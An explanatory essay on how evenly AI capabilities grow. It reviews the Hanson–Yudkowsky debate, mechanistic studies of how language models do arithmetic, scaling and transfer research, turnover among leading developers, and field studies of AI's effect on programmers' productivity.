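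General-purpose models could make the usefulness of AI grow far less evenly than specialised systems would. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and a separate system for each costs $10 million to develop. Developers would spend $10 billion in total and automate the tasks one at a time, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose that a general model costs $9 billion to develop, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 million. The total is the same, but all the automation comes from the last $1 billion. This would be true even if the model itself took thousands of small improvements to build.

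This example exaggerates the jump, because less capable general models are already useful for some tasks. A small model trained for a single job is also often cheaper to run, which is one of the advantages Drexler expected of specialised systems. But developers now often make such models by adapting or distilling a general one, so Drexler's many services may well be variations on a few shared models rather than independent inventions.

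### Scoring the 2008 debate

A 2023 review on the forum LessWrong went through the predictions in Hanson and Yudkowsky's published debate. For each one, the reviewer asked which man's supporters would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. The table lists each verdict with a possible objection. Most of the objections come from readers' comments.

| Prediction or question | Reviewer's verdict | Objection |
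|---|---|---|
| Cyc's approach would not work well | Yudkowsky was right | Cyc still has customers |
| AI would come before computer models of scanned brains | Yudkowsky was right, by a little | Both men were very unsure of the timing |
| AI systems would easily share what they had learned | Hanson was right | Developers mostly retrain from scratch, and merging two networks usually requires a common origin |
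| Improvements to one AI system would help others | Hanson was right | Yudkowsky may have meant changes that an AI makes to itself |
| Computing power would matter a great deal | Hanson was right | Today's algorithms might have achieved a lot on the hardware of 2008 |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Unclear | Language models depend on it, so Hanson should get the point |
| Would a few insights be enough? | Depends on the meaning | The Transformer is a simple idea |

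The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, mainly because of the evidence on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Every leading system since then has needed far more computing power. Someone who gives more weight to the failure of Cyc could judge that the two did equally well.

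The review wrongly claimed that DeepMind's StarCraft II program and OpenAI's Dota 2 program both needed human games to get started. The StarCraft II program did, but the Dota 2 program learned by playing itself and beat the world champions in 2019. It did rely on some hand-written scripts and on rewards its developers designed for particular achievements in the game. The correction slightly strengthens Yudkowsky's position on the question of human knowledge, though language models remain the more important case.

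Readers disagreed about so many of the verdicts that one compared the predictions to astrology, which people can interpret as correct after almost any outcome. In the last row of the table, for example, the verdict depends on the question being asked. Language models support Yudkowsky's view that a general system can have a simple design, but they may support Hanson's if the question is whether developers get from one model to the next through a few big discoveries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many small changes.

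Yudkowsky thinks that events went further in his direction than he had predicted. In 2021 he said he was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems". He has also claimed that Hanson's view did not allow for a model like GPT-3. Yudkowsky remembered making an argument about simple designs in the debate, but the reviewer searched for it there and could not find it.

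Yudkowsky was just as surprised by how fast these systems improved with more computing power. He had expected a large jump to require AI that rewrote itself, but now thought that developers could reach human-level systems by enlarging existing ones. He therefore found it more plausible that AI would stay at that level for a while before any rapid takeoff.

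## What trained models contain and whether their abilities rise together

A short training algorithm can produce either a simple model or a complicated one, so researchers have to examine trained models to find out which they have. They can look inside a network by recording and changing any number in it while it runs. They can also study behaviour, by checking whether models that do well at one kind of task do well at others, and whether training a model in one skill improves its other skills.

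### How models add

Addition is a good test case because it has a compact general procedure that children learn at school. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a split between researchers who find that language models use an algorithm and those who find that they combine rules of thumb.

Both camps rely on a technique called *activation patching*. Researchers run a model on one problem, save one component's output, and insert that output while the model works on a different problem. If the model's answer shifts towards the first problem's answer, the component helps to produce answers. The component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

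Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models they studied do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and identified a set of components that reproduces 96% of its performance on arithmetic problems it normally gets right. The set needed only about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or some 1.5% of the neurons there. They then plotted which problems activated each neuron. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the model's scores for the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular pattern of digits. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule, and 158 gets the highest total.

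"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. The rules appeared gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

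*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a third, Llama 3.1 8B, add numbers using a compact procedure. The models represent each number as a position on a line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. They add two numbers by adding their angles. For example, to add 7 and 5 on the circle that repeats every 10 units, where each unit is 36 degrees, a model adds 252 degrees and 180 degrees. The total, 432 degrees, is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the line determine the rest of the answer.

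To measure how much this explains, Kantamneni and Tegmark first showed that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. They then replaced those neurons' real inputs with values from their formula, which preserved about 75% of the performance. They could not find the step in which the network combines the two angles. The circles explained less in Llama than in the other models, and less for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, than for addition.

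The two accounts are more similar than they look. A model would need neurons that seem to follow narrow rules, such as one that responds when the result ends in 2, to read an answer off the circle of ten. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 supplies the approximate size, which that circle leaves out. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports this division of labour in other models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimated the size of 36 + 59 while another worked out that the answer ends in 5.

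Many narrow tests can even combine into a general procedure. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied small networks trained only on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Other researchers had taken differences between such networks as evidence that they used different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all use versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can identify a number. For instance, 32 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7.

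Whether a model's arithmetic counts as simple depends partly on the level of description. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) cautions that studies of this kind do not uniquely identify a model's mechanism. The error rates are still evidence against a clean algorithm. Someone who had mastered the school method would rarely get a sum of two numbers below 100 wrong, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of them right and Pythia 77.2%.

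### Mechanisms shared across tasks and languages

A mechanism is more general if a model uses it for tasks that look unrelated. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could move round that circle to the answer. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model usually gave the expected number, but its answer was sometimes 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

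Some of the model's errors came from the conversion, a weak specialised step that followed its general adding mechanism. In 63% of the month questions that the model answered wrongly, the transferred state still contained the correct sum.

The rules of thumb are shared as well. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A compact set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of about 50 of these neurons per layer from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. But only 31% of the shared neurons followed exactly the same kinds of rule in every format.

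Findings from one model may not hold in another. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 12B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. The circular features carried 84% of the measured effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma. The paper also compared sums typed as text with the same sums shown in a picture. The internal directions that control the answer for text were only 53% as effective for pictures, but a single rotation and rescaling raised this to 91%. Gemma therefore arranges numbers the same way for both, but stores the two arrangements at different angles.

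Grammar shows a similar mixture. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the attention heads that make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, using models from five families. The models relied on similar heads for languages with verb endings, but the pattern for languages without them, such as Chinese, was much less similar. English fell in between, and was closest to the languages with verb endings in the third person, where its verbs do change. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to two more features of grammar, including the movement of an object from its usual place, as in "what did she buy?" *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared mechanisms form even when no language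 dominates the training text, which suggests that models don't just translate everything into English.

A trained model is therefore simpler than a collection of separate tools for each task. In Amdahl's formula, sharing parts across tasks raises s, the fraction of the work that an improvement to one part affects. But adding numbers and choosing verb endings are still narrow jobs, and a model may contain a great many mechanisms this narrow. Nobody has found a single mechanism that carries out most of a model's thinking. These studies would probably miss one, because they are designed to find the components that let a model succeed at one chosen task.

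### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained how a model could improve smoothly even if it learns thousands of separate skills. They assumed that knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, and that a network has either learned a piece or not. Some pieces help with a large share of predictions and others with very few, and the network learns the most useful first.

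Number the skills from most to least frequently needed, and suppose that the share of predictions that need skill k is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

After the network has learned the first n skills, the loss that remains above its floor, E, is proportional to the total share of predictions that need a skill it lacks. Adding up those shares gives

L − E ∝ n^(−α).

For example, if α is 1, each skill's share is proportional to 1/k². The most common skill is needed in 61% of predictions and the tenth in 0.6%. A network with ten skills lacks the required skill in 5.8% of predictions. With 100 skills this falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in skills cuts the avoidable loss about tenfold, and the curve looks smooth because each skill adds little. The 101st skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss.

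Language models improve more slowly than in this example. In Hoffmann's scaling law, the part of the loss that depends on model size has an exponent of about 0.34. If the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its size, a network ten times larger would still have 46% of that part of the loss. The model also explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The score on a test that depends on one skill jumps when the network learns that skill, even though overall loss barely changes.

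The evidence for the theory is mixed. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial data built from separate tasks. For real language models, they grouped predictions by how each would change the network's weights, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the pattern the theory requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues.

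Michaud and colleagues assumed the pattern of frequencies, but *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives it from a mathematical model of the data. Its results suggest, however, that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. It also describes conditions in which scaling is smooth because the network approximates the data more and more closely, without learning separate skills. A smooth curve therefore does not by itself show that a model consists of separate pieces. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) covers training with limited data. Training on the same text again does not teach a network rare skills that the text never showed, so a larger network gains less without new text.

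Even if the theory is right, it does not rule out large innovations. A discovery that teaches a network one more skill would hardly matter, but one that halves the space each skill needs would let a network of the same size learn twice as many skills. In the example with α = 1, this would halve the avoidable loss.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than in people. In people, a single general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed about 80 openly available models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single dimension explained about 80% of the variance in the models' scores, and three dimensions explained about 97%. The second dimension mainly reflected performance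 in mathematics and programming.

Also in 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, along with a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. In work presented in 2025, Alex Kipnis and colleagues studied over 5,000 models and 28,632 questions from six tests, and also found a single common factor, which correlated at 0.94 with the models' total scores. However, many models in such collections are modified copies of a few originals, so 5,000 models provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 people would.

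Those tests consist mostly of short questions. In November 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed a more recent and varied set that included long tasks on a computer. The first dimension was again general ability. The second separated models that were good at carrying out such tasks, but weaker in mathematics and at interpreting images, from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models stood out so clearly on this second dimension that he called it "Claudiness". Because it follows one company's products, it probably reflects what that company chose to train for.

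The strong first factor may also reflect how developers build models more than how models think. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that each rises by ten points whenever a developer uses ten times more compute. Suppose also that models in a sample typically differ in compute by a factor of ten (one standard deviation), and that other causes, different for each ability, typically move its score by five points. Each score then has a variance of 125 (10² + 5²), of which 100 comes from compute, so the two scores correlate at 0.8. With eight such abilities, the first dimension would explain about 83% of the variance, close to what Ruan and colleagues found. Among models trained with equal compute, the correlation would be zero.

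Training data can also make abilities rise together. A developer who collects more and better text usually improves coverage of law, medicine and programming at the same time, and a company that wants a competitive product tries to raise all its scores. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. The general factor would be better evidence of a shared mechanism if it stayed strong among models with similar compute and data, or if improving one ability alone also raised the others.

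### Whether training in one skill improves others

Reinforcement learning makes the second of those tests possible, because developers can train a model on mathematics alone and then test its other abilities. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning, and most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other areas. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems in two ways and found that the method affected transfer. The model also improved at other kinds of task when they rewarded it for correct answers, but often got worse at them when they trained it to imitate written solutions.

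In the same year, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared how reinforcement learning improved a model in six areas. The model improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when they trained it on other areas. It improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when the training included those tasks. The first three areas are common in pre-training text and the other three are rare, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use what it already knows.

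Yang Yue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning had made good solutions more likely without adding many new ones. All three studies used fairly small open models and modest amounts of training, so the leading developers' systems may transfer more.

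Developers' spending suggests that transfer is still limited. They buy *training environments*, simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises a task and software checks the result. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives other examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and a startup called Mechanize turns real software into difficult training exercises.

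If practice at a few tasks had made models good at office work in general, much of this spending would be unnecessary, so the spending supports the toolkit view of what models contain. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, since a developer pays for a skill once and then copies it to every user. Even for a system that learns well, training a common skill in advance may be cheaper than having each copy learn it at work. Developers may also hope that enough varied practice will produce a general ability to handle unfamiliar jobs, much as varied text produced general knowledge.

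### How much data models need

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes these purchases as a sign that models lack a basic human ability, which is learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points out that people do not rehearse every program they might ever use before starting a job, but learn from a colleague's comments or their own mistakes. He argues that building in skills beforehand would be pointless if models were about to learn this way, and that AI that can do most jobs is not close if they are not. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the effort to the expert systems of the past, except that experts now supply worked examples instead of rules. Like Lenat's work on Cyc, the effort relies on people to supply the knowledge.

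Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn this. Patel replies that her job involves many such small judgements, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody would pay for a separate training process for each. Similarly, people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough and that robots lack a better learner.

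The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference in *sample efficiency*, or how much a learner gains from each example. Llama 3 also learned programming, medicine and several languages, and a child has years of sight, sound and touch as well as a brain shaped by evolution. On the contest's tests, the best entries in 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words. Even so, a person can learn an unfamiliar job from far fewer examples than current training methods need.

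Critics of Patel's argument reply that models also learn within a single task, from the instructions and examples they are given, and that this takes far less data than training. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, suggest that this ability has improved a good deal since Patel wrote. One reader of his post also argued that even if a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies collecting it at once can still learn a new job faster as a group. The reader admitted that this fails for tasks such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in a thousand places at once.

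Another reply is that AI itself could find the better learning method. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. The same reader answered that these systems would only need to speed up ordinary research, and that 5 to 15 years of progress might take one to three if they took over most of the programming and helped interpret experiments.

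### Whether data would slow an intelligence explosion

In a September 2026 analysis, Forethought accepts that shortages of data could delay the automation of AI research, because plenty of code exists but few records show how a good researcher decides what to try. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to build practice material for most parts of the job. Forethought still expects AI systems to match human researchers eventually by being faster, more numerous and better informed, even though they would still learn less from each example.

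That weakness would matter more once the systems started inventing new methods. Models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people have written about it. A new design would have no such literature, and a few papers written by AI would not replace it. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could make up for the missing literature by having AI produce a large and varied body of practice material, but this would take time and compute.

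Data quality would also become harder to improve. Developers now raise it by filtering out bad text and paying experts, which brings it closer to the best that people can produce. To go beyond that level, AI would have to create better examples than any it had seen. Forethought considers this possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But if better data accounts for much of the recent gain in software efficiency, as some of the experiments described earlier suggest, forecasts that extend past progress are too optimistic.

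Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same amount. If each step was going to take less time than the last, it still would. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. This conclusion assumes that the added difficulty stays constant. If each new method needed more practice material than the last, because it was further from anything people had written about, later steps would slow down more than earlier ones. Forethought gives no measurements that rule this out. It considers limited compute a more serious obstacle, since holding compute fixed might halve the research feedback, r.

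After such an explosion, AI would still have to learn the economy's other jobs. Forethought expects that by then it would learn from examples at least as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in one job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share these records, but Forethought thinks competition and high payments would persuade most of them. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

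The argument relies on distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both, and developers now use the Transformer for images and sound as well as text. Forethought therefore expects that a method developed on computer tasks would also work on physical ones. The examples are real, but both methods became famous because they worked widely, so a fair estimate would also have to count methods that worked in one area and failed elsewhere.

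An efficient general learning method is the clearest candidate for a missing compact innovation. The human brain shows that such learning is possible, but its efficiency may depend on a great deal of innate preparation, so the method may not be compact. Forethought lists several ways to develop one, including better training algorithms, better learning within a task, artificial practice data and an entirely new approach, and expects a combination to succeed. Patel expects learning on the job to improve in stages over another five to ten years, as learning from examples in a prompt has done since GPT-3. He thinks rivals would copy each partial success within months, so the first developer to make progress would not get far ahead.

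## The lead AI systems and developers have gained in practice

If the few-insights view is right, a developer who finds a powerful idea should pull far ahead of its rivals, and systems built on that idea should suddenly gain a large productivity advantage over people. Rankings of released models show how far leading developers have pulled ahead of their rivals. There is less evidence on how systems perform at useful work, and most of it comes from programming.

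### Who has led, and by how much

Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 tests, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest in that period, for 98 days.

The table lists the leaders from August 2025 onwards, according to Epoch AI's scores.

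| Model | Developer | Took first place | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
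| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | Still first in June 2026 |

The leading model changed much more often than the leading developer. OpenAI was in first place from 16 April 2025 until at least June 2026, apart from the 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led, but its margins were tiny. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.3 points less. Less than seven weeks after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

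The steps from one leader to the next were small too. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the largest step in the table, 3.4 points from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, equals less than three months of progress. The jumps that AI Impacts counted in other technologies each equaled at least ten years of progress. However, this kind of ranking could miss a large advance, because one big jump looks like a series of small ones if developers release partial versions along the way. The index also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released.

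### A large gain and a short lead

Reasoning models are the best test so far of what a compact innovation does for the company that finds it. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. The two models held first place for a little over six months, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. GPT-4o was probably o1's base model, and the full o1 scored 13.5 points more than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. At 15 points a year, that difference equals about eleven months of progress.

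The gain was therefore large. Rivals soon reproduced most of it, even though OpenAI had not published its training method. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored within a point of o1. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that several companies followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. It also gives a similar example from biology, where a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information to work from.

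Part of the explanation is that rivals learn from a successful product that the idea works, so they can put their effort into one promising direction instead of many. Researchers also talk to one another and change employers, taking what they know with them. The leading companies all have large budgets, so a rival can repeat an experiment at full scale once it knows which one to run. Ho points out that ideas and people move in both directions, so these routes favour the companies that are behind less than one might think.

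Distillation lets a developer copy what a model can do without learning how its makers did it. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 were enough to transfer much of its ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers, and one of them, MiniMax, may have collected 100 billion tokens. The copies are less capable than the original, though. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97%, a distilled model of similar size 94%, and a much smaller one 84%. On graduate-level science questions, the same three models scored 72%, 62% and 34%. A developer can prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to chosen customers.

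Because of these routes, a powerful idea may produce only a short lead. The length of the lead depends on how quickly others copy the idea, while the idea's power affects how far scores rise in the meantime. Short leads are therefore good evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of a project that stays ahead because nobody else has its insights, but much weaker evidence that no large insights exist. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a repeating cycle in which one company jumps ahead with new research and the others work out what it did and catch up.

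### How long it takes for abilities to spread

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how long an ability takes to become available to everyone. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of three months. For the period since January 2026, it put the average gap at four months, or 8 points on the index.

Those two figures don't quite match, because at 15 points a year a gap of 8 points equals more than six months of progress. This is probably because closed models advance in steps. A new closed model often scores well above the level an open model later reaches, which makes the delay look shorter than the gap in points suggests. Individual models can also be further behind than the average. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on 16 June 2026, scored 152.7, which a closed model, Gemini 3 Pro, had first passed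 seven months earlier.

The delay also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a September finding that they were about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open, have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

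Matching a rival's scores may be easier than matching its usefulness. Cloutier and his co-authors claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it appeared in January 2025, even though its scores caused a sensation. By August 2026, they thought the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's products profitable. If they are right, the commercial lead lasted longer than the lead on the index.

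All these delays occurred when people did most of the research. If AI sped up research, the same delays could leave rivals much further behind, as the growth model showed.

### The pace of progress

An innovation could also speed up progress without giving anyone a long lead. According to Epoch AI, the rate of progress on the index nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning.

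We would expect this kind of effect if the intermediate position were right, but the timing matches only roughly, because the estimated change came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The earlier pace also looks slow partly because the best score did not rise at all during GPT-4's year in first place. And Epoch AI warns that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the size of the change depends partly on weak data.

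METR instead measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take to do the task. In its revised estimates, METR (2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

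The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. METR's January figures imply that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold a year), every 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's data, starting in October 2024. All of these estimates describe much the same measurements, so none deserves much weight on its own.

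The tasks are also now too short to measure the best systems reliably. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but describes values above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Some releases have no measurement because METR lacks the capacity to test every model. A jump in ability among the newest systems could therefore go unmeasured. A newer test, MirrorCode, lets AI work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch. The best score as of July 2026 was 56%.

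Even if we knew a model's time horizon exactly, we could infer little about its effect on productivity. Suppose a person gives a model a four-hour task, spends half an hour writing instructions and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the model fails. With a 50% chance of success, the person spends an average of 2.5 hours instead of four, a gain of 1.6×. If writing instructions and checking took no time, the gain would still be only 2×. With the half hour included, raising the chance of success on the same task to 80% would increase the gain to about 3×. Higher reliability on ordinary tasks may therefore matter more for useful work than the ability to attempt longer ones.

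### From faster work to finished products

The available field studies compare people's output with and without AI, not AI systems directly with people, so they could miss most of the advantage of a system that works alone. Results from earlier studies range from a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source programmers to speed-ups of 21% to 56% on isolated tasks.

One of the longest studies, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), follows a software company whose head of technology announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before adding them. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in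 April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to developers whose use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46× at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came immediately, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time, but because the developers chose when to start, no method can settle how large the effect is.

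The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But colleagues could not keep up with the additional code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring but does not show how valuable the new code was. Output rose by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022. In older projects it rose by 12%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

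Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also measured the effect on finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI without any public sign of it. As a check, they applied the same method to two products that do not use AI and found very small effects. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

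| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one can replace very little of the other. If the two have equal weight in one stage of the work, the standard formula is

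output = (½ · code^(−3) + ½ · effort^(−3))^(−1/3),

where all three quantities start at 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. This is a stricter version of the bottleneck that Amdahl's law describes.

Users gained even less than the releases suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were publishing more new apps overall across four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the stores. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study covers only public projects, so it leaves out the software that companies write for themselves, and it counts releases without measuring whether each one now contains more improvements than before.

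Finished output has risen much faster in at least one area. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws by itself, and its partners were already using it to find and fix them. The organisations may also have assigned more people to the task. Even so, this is the clearest sign so far of a sudden gain in useful work, in an area where flaws are hard to find but a computer can often confirm them.

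### Automation of AI research

Gains in programmers' productivity matter more for the dispute if they make AI itself improve faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI companies' gains from using AI in their own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but it expected this to change within a few years.

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

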